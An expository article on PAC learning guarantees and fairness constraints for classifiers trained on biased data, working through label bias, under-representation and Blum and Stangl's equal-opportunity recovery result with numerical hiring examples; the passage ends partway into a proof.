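# Fair Classifiers from Biased Training Data: What PAC Learning Theory Guarantees

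## What PAC learning promises, and why biased data breaks the promise

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two kinds using their recorded features. For example, an employer's screening tool takes an application and outputs 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Engineers rarely write such rules by hand. They give a learning algorithm training data, which consists of past cases labeled with the right answers, and the algorithm picks a rule that fits them. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies when a rule picked this way will also do well on new cases, and how many past cases that takes.

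Research on algorithmic fairness studies a different property of the same rules: how their decisions and mistakes affect different groups of people. Both subjects matter when the past cases misrepresent one of the groups, which is a common problem in practice. For example, if a firm spent years overlooking qualified women, qualified women will be scarce in its files. Whether a learner can use those files to find a rule that is accurate and fair for the people who actually apply is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends heavily on how the files became biased.

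### The guarantee

Give each applicant some features x and a true label y, which is 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not. Applicants come from a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), and nobody knows D. The error of a classifier h is the chance that it gets a random applicant wrong:

L_D(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y), for (x, y) drawn from D.

The learner receives m examples, each drawn independently from D. It must choose its classifier from a hypothesis class H, a set of candidates fixed before the data arrive. For example, H could consist of the rules "accept if the test score exceeds t" for every possible t.

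PAC learning theory goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which treated learning as a computational task. In that paper, a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable if some algorithm can find a good approximation to any rule in the class, whatever the distribution of the examples, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. A single adjustable parameter controls both the quality of the approximation and the chance of failure. When it is set to 20, the algorithm has at least a 95% chance of returning a rule that gives no false positives and misses at most 5% of the true cases. Valiant noted that two separate parameters would be more precise, and that other settings might allow both false positives and false negatives.

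Later work made both changes. In the form that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give in their textbook, a class H is PAC learnable if there are an algorithm and a sample size m(ε, δ) with the following property. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and for every distribution D, an algorithm that sees at least m(ε, δ) examples returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier ĥ with

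L_D(ĥ) ≤ min L_D(h) + ε, where the minimum runs over all h in H.

The accuracy parameter ε is how much worse the learned rule may be than the best rule in the class. The confidence parameter δ is the allowed probability of doing worse than that, since a random sample can always be so unrepresentative that no algorithm could learn well from it.

This is the agnostic version, which assumes nothing about how good the best rule is. In the realizable version, some rule in the class makes no errors, so the minimum error is zero and the learner's error is at most ε. Valiant's original setting was realizable, but hiring is not, because two applicants with identical files can perform differently on the job.

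The obvious algorithm is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses a classifier in H that makes the fewest errors on the training data. ERM can fail badly if H is too rich. For example, H might contain a rule that accepts exactly those past applicants marked as qualified in the training data and rejects everyone else. ERM could choose this rule because it makes no training errors, even though it would reject every new applicant.

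ERM works because of uniform convergence, which means that with a large enough sample, the training error of every rule in the class is simultaneously close to its true error. If the two differ by at most ε/2 for every rule h, then the rule ERM chooses has a true error at most ε/2 above its training error. That training error is no higher than the best rule's training error, which is at most ε/2 above the best rule's true error. The true error of ERM's choice is therefore at most ε above the best rule's, which is the PAC guarantee.

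For a finite class, the sample size follows in two steps. For one fixed rule, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding bounds the chance of a gap larger than ε/2 by 2·exp(−mε²/2). Adding up this chance over all |H| rules and requiring the total to stay below δ gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

With 1,000 candidate rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula asks for 8,478 examples. A million candidate rules would need 14,004, so the size of the class matters surprisingly little. Precision is the expensive part: halving ε to 0.025 pushes the figure for 1,000 rules up to 33,910. (In the realizable case the requirement grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and 199 examples would do.)

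Many useful classes, including the test-score thresholds, are infinite, so the count |H| is useless for them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces it. This is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can accept or reject any single applicant, but no threshold accepts an applicant who scored 40 while rejecting one who scored 60. Rules that accept a band of scores have dimension 2, and rules that accept a rectangle in two features have dimension 4. The number of adjustable parameters is often a fair guide to the VC dimension, but not always. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a class built from sine waves that has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

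Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) that a class is learnable from a bounded number of examples, whatever the distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A class with infinite dimension can fit every possible labeling of some arbitrarily large sets of points, so the labels already seen in such a set carry no information about the rest. With a finite dimension d, the sample size needed in the agnostic case grows roughly as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², and ERM achieves this rate.

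### Three ways to ask for fairness

The guarantee does not involve groups. Suppose every applicant belongs to group A or group B. The three group fairness criteria most common in the literature each require some rate to be equal in both groups.

Demographic parity looks only at decisions:

P(h(x) = 1 | A) = P(h(x) = 1 | B).

Under demographic parity, an employer who accepts 30% of the applicants from group A must accept 30% of those from group B. This criterion does not depend on who is qualified, and in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to it, both of which they trace to earlier work. An employer can satisfy parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. Parity also rules out a perfect classifier when the share of qualified people (the base rate)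 differs between the groups, because accepting exactly the qualified applicants would mean accepting a different percentage of each group.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that do use the true label. Equal opportunity compares only the qualified:

P(h(x) = 1 | y = 1, A) = P(h(x) = 1 | y = 1, B).

In hiring, a qualified applicant must have the same chance of acceptance in either group. The criterion places no limit on what happens to the unqualified. Equalized odds adds that limit by requiring the equation above together with its counterpart for y = 0:

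P(h(x) = 1 | y = 0, A) = P(h(x) = 1 | y = 0, B).

An employer who gives unqualified candidates the benefit of the doubt only if they belong to one group violates equalized odds, even if qualified candidates from both groups are accepted at the same rate. A perfect classifier always passes both of these tests, but so does one that rejects everybody, which is why a fairness criterion must be combined with an accuracy requirement.

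Exact equality is rare in practice, so researchers usually measure the gap, the absolute difference between the two sides. For example, *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) scores a classifier by its error plus a chosen multiple of its gap.

### A thousand applicants

An example with 1,000 applicants, 750 in group A and 250 in group B, illustrates the criteria. Suppose the best available rule, h*, accepts half of each group, and that 80% of the people it accepts and 20% of those it rejects are truly qualified. This example fits the model in *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019), where the best rule accepts the same share of both groups and has the same error rate on each, with the errors spread evenly.

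| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Accepted and qualified | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Accepted but unqualified | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Rejected but qualified | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Rejected and unqualified | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Errors of h* | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The rule h* makes 200 errors, an error rate of 20%, and since it is the best rule available, this is an agnostic problem. It accepts 300 of the 375 qualified people in group A and 100 of the 125 in group B. That is 80% in both, so equal opportunity holds. The rule also accepts 20% of the unqualified people in each group (75 of 375 and 25 of 125), which gives equalized odds, and it accepts half of each group overall, which gives demographic parity. All three criteria hold because the example is symmetric, above all because the base rates are equal, with half of each group qualified. Real populations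 seldom have this symmetry.

The counts stand for exact proportions in the population. A random sample of 1,000 people would be rather small. With 1,000 candidate rules and δ = 0.05, the formula above guarantees only that ERM's error is within about 0.15 of the best error.

A classifier within that margin can still be very unfair. Suppose a rule follows h* in group A and rejects everyone in group B. It makes the same 150 errors as h* in group A and 125 errors in group B, 275 in all. Its error rate is 27.5%, only 7.5 percentage points above the best possible, which is within the margin that a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.1 allows. Yet it accepts 80% of the qualified people in group A and none in group B. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) addresses this shortcoming of the classical bounds by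 using PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern classifiers drawn at random from a learned distribution, to cover the fairness gap as well as the error.

With clean data and a class of finite VC dimension, more examples do solve the problem here. Once ε falls below 0.075, the guarantee rules out the blanket rejection of group B, and as ε shrinks further it allows fewer extra errors in either group. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues that even clean data cannot guarantee equal performance across groups, even when a perfect rule exists. The theorem behind this claim allows any labelling of the cases, with no hypothesis class to restrict it, so it doesn't contradict the PAC guarantee. The theorem is also weaker than the claim, because it only bounds a ratio of the two groups' error rates from below by 1/4, and a ratio of 1, which is perfect equality, satisfies that bound. Still, a learner may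 do worse on a small group simply because the group supplies few examples.

### The wrong target

All of this assumed that the training examples come from the true distribution D, on which the classifier will be used. If the records misrepresent group B, the examples come from a different, biased distribution D′. The argument for ERM still works, but with D′ in place of D. With high probability, the learner finds a rule whose error on D′ is within ε of the best rule's, but this doesn't guarantee that the rule is close to the best on D.

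More data cannot help with this, as a short calculation shows. If no event differs in probability by more than τ between the two distributions, then moving from D to D′ changes the error of any rule by at most τ. ERM's choice is within ε of the best on D′, so it is within ε + 2τ of the best on D, because the error of the chosen rule and the error of the best rule can each change by τ. A larger sample drives ε towards zero but does not change 2τ. If a tenth of the probability is in the wrong place, the bound on excess error cannot fall below 0.2, which in the example would allow twice as many errors as h* makes.

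This is a worst case, and the bias may do no damage. ERM picks the rule with the lowest error on the training data. In the example, h* accepts one part of group B because the qualified outnumber the unqualified there by 100 to 25. If some qualified people are missing from the records but the rest still form a majority, ERM still correctly accepts that part. ERM rejects the whole part if the distortion reverses the majority, and a sample ten times larger only makes the rejection more certain. Blum and Stangl study this failure with unlimited data, so sample size cannot be the cause.

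Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, measured the effect of corrupted labels on a task that doesn't involve groups of people. In MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, they changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A classifier trained on the true labels got 97.85% of the test images right, while one trained in the ordinary way on the corrupted labels got 88.18%.

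The goal is recovery, the literature's term for training on D′ and still getting the rule that is best on D. Recovery is impossible in general. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that an adversary who can rewrite a random fraction of the records can defeat any learner, however large the sample. Recovery therefore requires both a limit on how the data can be distorted and some change in what the learner does.

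### What "without changing the data" means

"Without changing the data" means that nobody relabels, resamples or repairs the stored records. The learner's objective, the quantity it minimises, may still change. It may include a constraint, as in "the fewest training errors among the rules that satisfy equal opportunity", or weights that make some mistakes count more than others.

Surveys of the field group its methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training. *Fair-OBNC* (2024), for example, corrects labels according to how likely they are to be wrong, building fairness criteria into the correction. Post-processing adjusts the finished classifier. Hardt and colleagues override some of its decisions, at random if necessary, based on the original output and the person's group. In-processing changes the training itself and is the most common choice. Of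 the 341 publications counted in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 use in-processing, 123 use pre-processing and 56 use post-processing, with some using more than one.

Constraints are an in-processing method, but weights are harder to classify. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) puts them under pre-processing, while *Fair-OBNC* lists reweighting among the in-processing methods. A record with weight 3 affects the training error exactly as three copies of it would, but weighting leaves the data file unchanged, so anyone can still inspect it as it was collected.

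Training on altered labels or features may also carry legal risk. Jiang and Nachum, citing the legal scholarship of Barocas and Selbst, warn that a court could see it as training on falsified data. Their own method changes only the weights on the training examples. On the corrupted digits it reached 96.16% accuracy, most of the way back to the result with true labels, though it was given the correct share of 2s (10%).

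Some methods enforce a fairness constraint by solving a weighted accuracy problem in which a person's target label can differ from the recorded one. These methods don't alter the data file, so they count here as leaving the data unchanged, but a lawyer applying a stricter standard might disagree.

Constraints and weights both need information that the records cannot supply. A file with few qualified people from group B is equally consistent with a population where few people in the group are qualified and with one like that in the table, where half are qualified but most of those are missing from the file. The best rules for the two populations can differ, and more data from the same source won't help distinguish between them.

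## Writing down how the data became biased

Suppose the employer in the 1,000-applicant example wrongly recorded 40% of the 125 qualified people in group B as unqualified, with the same error rate among those the best rule h* accepts and those it rejects. The file then contains 75 positives from group B, a rate of 30% instead of 50%. Of the 125 members of B whom h* accepts, 100 are qualified but only 60 (48%) have a positive label.

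A second employer has the same file, but in this case every label is correct, so only 75 of the 250 people in group B are qualified. For the first employer, the most accurate rule is h*, which makes 50 errors in group B, while rejecting the whole group would make 125. For the second, h* makes 80 errors in group B and rejecting everyone in it makes 75, so the most accurate rule rejects all of B. A learner sees only the file, so it must give both employers the same rule, which cannot be the most accurate one for both.

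With these numbers, the mistakes differ in cost. Using h* costs the second employer 5 extra errors, while rejecting B costs the first employer 75. Heavier bias removes that comfort. If the first employer had mislabeled 80% of B's qualified people, and the second had an identical file with correct labels, the wrong choice would cost 75 extra errors in the first world and 85 in the second. (A learner held to equal opportunity would keep h* in the original example, because h* accepts 80% of the recorded positives in both groups. That suits the first employer and costs the second a little accuracy.)

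In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) use a counting argument to show that the problem is general. They split people by group and by one other yes-or-no feature, holding everything else fixed, which gives four kinds of people. For each kind, the data supply one number, the share with a positive record. That number depends on three unknowns: the share who deserve a positive decision, the rate at which deserving people are denied one, and the rate at which undeserving people receive one. This gives four equations for twelve unknowns, and a bias model supplies the missing equations by assumption.

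### Missing people and wrong labels

The simplest models come from Blum and Stangl. Under-representation bias works as follows:

1. Draw a person from the true distribution, with their true label.
2. If the person belongs to group A, keep the record.
3. If the person belongs to group B, keep the record with probability β_POS if they are qualified and β_NEG if they are not.

This could happen if some qualified candidates from group B had better options elsewhere and never applied. The model assumes that the missing people are a random sample of the qualified ones. If the best candidates were the most likely to go elsewhere, whether a person appeared in the data would depend on their features as well as their label, and the model would be wrong.

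Label bias removes nobody from the training data, but each qualified member of B receives a negative label with probability ν. Blum and Stangl's example is an automated résumé scorer trained on the past scores of a prejudiced hiring manager. The bias is one-sided because nobody unqualified gets a positive label. Here too, the bias does not depend on the features, so the manager overlooks brilliant and borderline candidates equally often.

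Ordinary ERM starts to reject all of B once either kind of bias passes a threshold that depends on η, the error rate of h* (20% in the example). If the only bias is missing positives, this happens when β_POS falls below η/(1 − η), which is 0.25 here. Under label bias, it happens when ν rises above (1 − 2η)/(2(1 − η)), which is 0.375 here, so the 40% in the two-worlds example is just past the threshold.

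| Bias in group B | Accepted by h*: positive / negative labels | Rejected by h*: positive / negative labels | Recorded positive rate | What ERM does with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 25 | 25 / 100 | 50% | follows h* |
| Under-representation, β_POS = 3/7 | 43 / 25 | 11 / 100 | 30% | follows h* |
| Under-representation, β_POS = 1/5 | 20 / 25 | 5 / 100 | 17% | rejects everyone |
| Label bias, ν = 0.4 | 60 / 65 | 15 / 110 | 30% | rejects everyone |

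Two rows have the same recorded positive rate of 30%, but ERM handles one correctly and fails on the other. Mislabeling a positive person as negative removes a positive and adds a negative, whereas leaving that person out of the data only removes a positive. An analyst who knows that B's recorded rate is too low therefore also needs to know whether positives were mislabeled or left out.

The two processes can also occur together. In Blum and Stangl's combined model, people first go missing at rates that depend on their true labels, and each remaining positive label is then flipped with probability ν. In one of their examples, this leaves the recorded positive rate unchanged. Suppose that 60 of 240 people in group B are qualified and that h* is perfect. Two thirds of the unqualified people go missing, leaving 60, and half of the qualified people get negative labels. The data now has 120 people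 and 30 positives, so the recorded rate is 25%, the same as the true rate. But the people whom h* accepts have 30 positive and 30 negative labels, so h* makes 30 errors on this data, the same number as rejecting everyone, and ERM cannot distinguish between the two.

Other models allow labels to be wrong in both directions. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) lists one in which each group has two flip rates, one for positives recorded as negatives and one for negatives recorded as positives. A group's two rates must add up to less than 1, or a positive label would no longer be a sign of being qualified. A hiring committee could produce such data by underrating good candidates from group B and overrating weak candidates from group A, which would put errors in both groups' records.

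Sharma and Deshpande also describe a shift in base rates. The qualified people in a group look the same in the file as in the population, and so do the unqualified people, but the proportions of the two are different. A file from a recession year might have this property if the firm then attracted far more qualified applicants than it does now. Within a single group, under-representation has the same effect on the labels as a base-rate shift. The difference is that it also shrinks the group's share of the file. (All these models transform the probability of a positive label by formulas of one common type, which makes it possible to analyse them together. Arbitrary corruption, by contrast, follows no such formula.)

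### When an earlier decision hides the outcome

Sometimes a label is missing because of an earlier decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of banks, which never observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and bail, where nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have failed to appear in court. This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised in 2017. A closely related problem in medical statistics is verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in selected patients, estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong.

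The hidden label may exist, as with an undiagnosed disease, or may never exist, as with the repayment of a loan that was never made. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) handles both cases. It also notes that demographic parity can still be measured because it needs no labels, but that criteria such as equal opportunity cannot be measured properly on the accepted people alone.

What the record-keeper does with the missing labels matters a great deal. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study the common medical practice of counting untested patients as healthy. They call the result disparate censorship when groups are tested at different rates, as with women, whom doctors under-test for heart disease. If the test is perfect and, among people with features x, the true label doesn't depend on who gets tested, then

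P(recorded positive | x, group) = P(truly positive | x) · P(tested | x, group).

Suppose an employer assesses everyone in group A but only a random 60% of group B, and records the rest of B as unqualified. This produces label bias with ν = 0.4 and the same file as in the two-worlds example, even though the employer never judged any individual with prejudice.

Leaving out the untested people would avoid the false negatives and, in this simple case, remove the bias entirely. It works less well when testing follows a strict rule, such as testing only patients with certain symptoms, because the remaining data then include nobody comparable to patients without those symptoms. It can also fail if testing depended on something that wasn't recorded, such as a doctor's impression of the patient.

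Chang and Wiens instead estimate the missing labels. Their algorithm first trains a model on the tested patients and estimates every patient's chance of being tested. It then repeatedly gives untested patients the model's predicted probabilities as provisional labels and refits the model, with a penalty that depends on the chance of testing. On simulated data, and on hospital records with simulated testing policies, this reduced the difference in performance between groups while ranking patients about as well as the competing methods. The algorithm still learns nothing about patients who had no chance of being tested.

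*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It examines what one can still infer from selectively observed labels about the best attainable combinations of fairness and accuracy.

### Where the parameters come from

Blum and Stangl estimate the chosen model's parameters by comparing the groups, assuming that group A's data are trustworthy and that the true base rates are equal. In the example, the recorded positive rates are 30% in B and 50% in A, and the calculation depends on the model. Under label bias, B's recorded rate is (1 − ν) times its true rate, so ν = 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.4. Under pure under-representation, β_POS is the ratio of recorded positives to negatives in B divided by the same ratio in A, or (30/70)/(50/50) = 3/7.

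The estimate is also noisy. With 750 people in A and 250 in B, a rough 95% interval for ν runs from 0.28 to 0.52, which includes values on both sides of the 0.375 threshold. The estimate is also sensitive to errors in group A. If the employer had also recorded 20% of A's unqualified people as qualified, A's recorded rate would be 60% and the calculation would give ν = 0.5.

A small correctly labeled sample removes the need to assume equal base rates. For example, the employer could carefully reassess 100 random people from group B. About 50 would be qualified, and the share of those 50 with a negative label in the file estimates ν. The margin of error is about the same as before, roughly 0.14 either way. This method requires someone who can determine the correct labels, which is easier for an exam result than for a person's suitability for a job they never held.

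*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) builds such estimates into training. The bias model is written in ProbLog, a programming language whose logical rules can carry probabilities. One rule might be that a lender wrongly rejects 10% of the creditworthy people from a poor neighborhood. A neural network predicts the true label, the ProbLog program converts this into a prediction of the recorded label, and training compares that prediction with the label in the data. In the earlier example, the network could predict 0.8 for the members of B whom h* accepts, the program would multiply by 0.6, and the result would match the recorded 48%. After training, the user discards the program and uses the network alone to predict true labels.

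The method also covers biased features. For example, "days worked in the past three years" understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave. Another template covers historical bias, in which past discrimination has changed people's real circumstances, for instance by lowering their incomes so that they default more often.

Adriaensen and colleagues warn against learning the bias parameters and the classifier together from the biased data, because more than one combination can then be the best fit. In the example, 0.8 × 0.6 and 0.48 × 1 fit the file equally well, which is the two-worlds problem. If the parameters come from another source, small errors in them do little harm. In their synthetic test with a true bias probability of 0.3, accuracy was highest when the assumed value was correct and changed little near it.

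They also used data on 856 students. The true labels were real exam results, and the biased labels were guesses by annotators whom researchers had primed against male students. Given the bias probabilities, their method predicted the true results better than the other bias-mitigation methods tested. A simpler program that allowed no errors in the students' favor did even better, perhaps because only 149 students had failed, too few to estimate the rate of such errors well. These findings are encouraging, but they only show how the method performs when someone already knows the bias rates.

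Zhang and colleagues reduce their twelve unknowns to four without a correctly labeled sample. They assume that people with the same relevant features are equally deserving regardless of group, that errors only hurt the disadvantaged group and help the advantaged one, and that one feature predicts who is deserving without affecting the error rates. In the example, whether h* accepts a person can serve as that feature. The recorded positive rates are 80% and 20% in group A and 48% and 12% in group B, and their formula correctly returns true rates of 80% and 20% for B. But it would return the same rates for the second employer, because the assumption that people with equal features are equally deserving rules out the second world.

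Data can refute these assumptions, for instance if B had a higher recorded rate than A among otherwise similar people, but can't confirm them. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend checking how much the estimate changes when the assumptions fail. In their simulations with 4,000 people, the 95% confidence intervals for overall unfairness contained the true value 96% of the time when the assumptions held, and 84% of the time when 10% of the decisions assumed to be error-free were wrong.

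Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a 2004 field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés under randomly assigned names. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of all the decisions differed from the deserved one, almost entirely because employers passed over deserving applicants with Black-sounding names. The estimated discrimination varied too much within group B for a single ν to describe it. It was concentrated in applications for sales jobs, where a group of between 100 and 200 applicants had an estimated chance of around 60% of being denied a callback they deserved.

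### Finding the wrong labels

If an analyst could identify the individual mislabeled records, they could calculate the flip rate. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) try to find such records in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates how the loss on one test case would change if a training example counted slightly more. They score each training example by averaging this estimate over all the test cases the model gets wrong. Examples with high scores push the model towards its mistakes, so their labels are suspect.

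In a set of images of handwritten 4s and 9s, the researchers relabeled 20% of the 9s as 4s. A suitable cutoff score flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. False labels were much harder to detect in chest X-rays. After the researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for one condition to negative, the false labels still tended to score higher than the correct ones, but the scores overlapped heavily. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training examples had false labels. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because a large network requires a cruder approximation.

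The method also needs test cases with trustworthy labels, because it defines harm by the model's mistakes on them. If the same prejudiced manager had labeled the test cases, the model's agreement with that manager would count as success. Influence scores therefore don't solve the two-worlds problem, though they do make a correctly labeled sample more useful.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) proposes that datasets come with a "data bias profile", a short summary of measured biases that would help developers choose a remedy. Its experiments found that label bias was a major cause of unfairness, while a shortage of training examples from a group mattered less than people commonly believe. This shortage differs from Blum and Stangl's under-representation, in which an example's chance of being missing depends on its label. When the labels were biased, adding more members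 of the disadvantaged group could make matters worse for them, much as a larger sample only makes ERM more likely to reject group B.

### Is the recorded difference real?

Without correct labels, much depends on whether the groups really differ. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the traits a decision should rest on, such as ability, from the measurements used in their place, such as test scores. Since nobody can observe the traits directly, a designer must assume something about them. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are essentially accurate. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the true traits, so differences in the measurements come from errors in measuring them. In the example, the first employer's case fits "we're all equal" and the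 second's fits "what you see is what you get".

"We're all equal" can be read as a factual claim about the groups, or as a decision to treat them as equal because any difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues treat these as one axiom because the mathematics is the same. The difference matters for a learning guarantee because, on the second reading, the "true distribution" describes an idealised population, and a rule that is accurate for that population may make more errors on the people who actually apply.

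Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, connect each worldview to a fairness test. They object to decisions that differ between groups by more than the true traits do. If the groups are equal, avoiding this requires demographic parity. If the records are accurate, equalized odds is enough. When the groups are wrongly assumed to be equal, demographic parity limits accuracy, averaged over the two groups, to 1 minus half the true difference in base rates, so the second employer could not exceed 90% even with a perfect way of assessing candidates. Equalized odds allows a classifier to widen the true difference between the groups if the labels are wrongly assumed to be accurate.

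*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that these worldviews also underlie the supposed conflict between treating similar individuals alike and treating groups alike, because either approach can adopt either worldview. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) treats unequal base rates as a fact about society and suggests removing their causes, so that demographic parity and equalized odds would no longer conflict. Removing the causes may well be the best long-term answer, but it doesn't help an employer who has to choose a classifier this year.

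The evidence for equal base rates is limited to particular domains. Blum and Stangl cite policing research that found very different arrest rates between groups for some crimes the groups commit at similar rates, and they accept that the assumption may not be realistic everywhere. The résumé experiment is good evidence of biased labels, because employers treated equivalent applications differently. But the researchers made the two sets of résumés equivalent by assigning the names at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether real applicants from the two groups are equally qualified on average.

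Yeom and Tschantz think that neither extreme is likely in practice, and propose a compromise in which a fraction α of the recorded difference is real. In the example the recorded difference is 20 percentage points. If label bias explains the rest, h* remains the most accurate rule unless α exceeds about 0.94, because a flip rate of just over 4% would mean that most of the members of B whom h* accepts are truly qualified. An employer who is unsure about the worldviews can therefore be fairly confident about the rule. That confidence depends on the recorded 48% being close to half. If the file instead looked as it would after an 80% flip rate, with a recorded difference of 40 points, h* would be the most accurate rule only if less than about 47% of that difference were real.

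## Choosing a fairness constraint that leads back to the right classifier

Once the bias in group B's records is strong enough, an ordinary learner rejects the whole group, however much data it has. Blum and Stangl proved that adding an equal opportunity constraint often prevents this. The learner still picks the rule with the fewest errors on the biased records, but only from rules that satisfy equal opportunity on those records. Under fairly broad conditions, this rule is h*, the best rule for the real applicants. The method doesn't require knowing how strong the bias is, or whether group B's qualified people are missing from the records or mislabeled.

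So even an employer who cares only about accuracy can have a reason to impose a fairness constraint, but it has to be the right one. In the 1,000-applicant example, h* satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds on the real population, but on biased records the three constraints can lead to three different rules.

### What the theorem assumes

Blum and Stangl's result concerns a stylised population:

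- Each group has its own best rule, and the learner may use a different rule for each group. (If one rule were best for both, the learner could find it from group A's reliable records alone.)
- Both rules accept the same share p of their group.
- Both rules have the same error rate η, which is below one half, and the errors are spread evenly. Whatever a person's features, there is a chance η that their true label differs from the rule's decision.
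- Group B makes up a share r of the population.
- Group A's records are accurate, and group B's follow the combined bias model, with survival rates β_POS and β_NEG and flip rate ν.
- The data are unlimited.

In the running example, p = 0.5, η = 0.2 and r = 0.25. Equal acceptance rates and equal error rates together imply equal base rates, so the theorem applies only when the groups really are equally qualified. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions.

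### Two tests for a constraint

A constraint leads back to h* if h* meets two conditions on the biased data. First, h* must satisfy the constraint, because the learner has no other data on which to check it and will discard h* if it appears unfair. Second, h* must make the fewest errors of all the rules that satisfy the constraint. Otherwise the learner will choose a rule that looks better on the biased data but is worse for the real applicants.

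Equal opportunity always admits h*. The bias removes or relabels group B's positives at random, so the recorded positives are a representative sample of B's qualified people. Since h* accepts 80% of the qualified people in B, it also accepts 80% of the recorded positives. The same reasoning applies to every other rule, so, as Sharma and Deshpande point out, the rules that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data are exactly the ones that satisfy it on the true population, for any distribution and any hypothesis class.

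Whether h* also has the fewest errors depends on the numbers. Blum and Stangl's theorem states that it does if two inequalities hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_POS(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_NEG] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_NEG − ηβ_POS(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first inequality holds when recorded positives outnumber recorded negatives among all the people h* accepts, and the second holds when recorded negatives outnumber recorded positives among all the people h* rejects. In both, the term with (1 − r) is group A's contribution and the term with r is group B's.

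If the left side of the first inequality is negative, the learner rejects everyone in both groups. If the left side of the second is negative, it accepts everyone. The two left sides can't both be negative for the same data.

An unconstrained learner needs the same majorities within group B alone, because it can change B's rule without changing A's. Equal opportunity ties the groups together, so the counts are pooled and A's accurate records can outweigh B's distorted ones. With label bias alone, equal opportunity divides the unconstrained learner's limit on the flip rate by r. That limit is 0.375 in the example, so with r = 0.25 it rises to 1.5. Since a flip rate can't exceed 1, the constrained learner can tolerate any rate below 1, the point at which all of B's positives are erased.

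### The example with 900 records

Suppose the file is missing four in five of group B's qualified people, so β_POS = 0.2. Only 25 of B's 125 positives remain. The file now has 900 records, 750 from A and 150 from B.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by h*, positive label | 300 | 20 | 320 |
| Accepted by h*, negative label | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Rejected by h*, positive label | 75 | 5 | 80 |
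| Rejected by h*, negative label | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Recorded errors of h* | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Recorded errors if everyone is rejected | 375 | 25 | 400 |
| Recorded errors if everyone is accepted | 375 | 125 | 500 |

In group B, h* makes 30 recorded errors and rejecting everyone makes 25. Unconstrained ERM therefore uses h* in A and rejects all of B, for a total of 175 errors. Equal opportunity rules out this combination because 80% of the recorded positives are accepted in A and none in B. Under the constraint, a classifier that rejects all of B must also reject all of A, which brings the total to 400 errors. Accepting everyone makes 500 errors and h* makes 180, so constrained ERM selects h*.

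The formulas agree. The left sides of the two inequalities are 0.44 and 0.64. In the original population, h* accepts 500 people and rejects 500. Multiplying each left side by 500 gives 220 and 320, the margins by which h* beats rejecting everyone and accepting everyone, respectively.

On the file, the constraint seems to add five errors (180 instead of 175), but for the 1,000 real applicants, it reduces errors from 275 to 200.

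### Why no other rule does better

Many other rules also satisfy equal opportunity, and the proof's main task is to rule them out. Within one group, a rule can differ from h* by rejecting some people h* accepts, by accepting some people h* rejects, or by doing both. The proof first shows that doing both never has an advantage.

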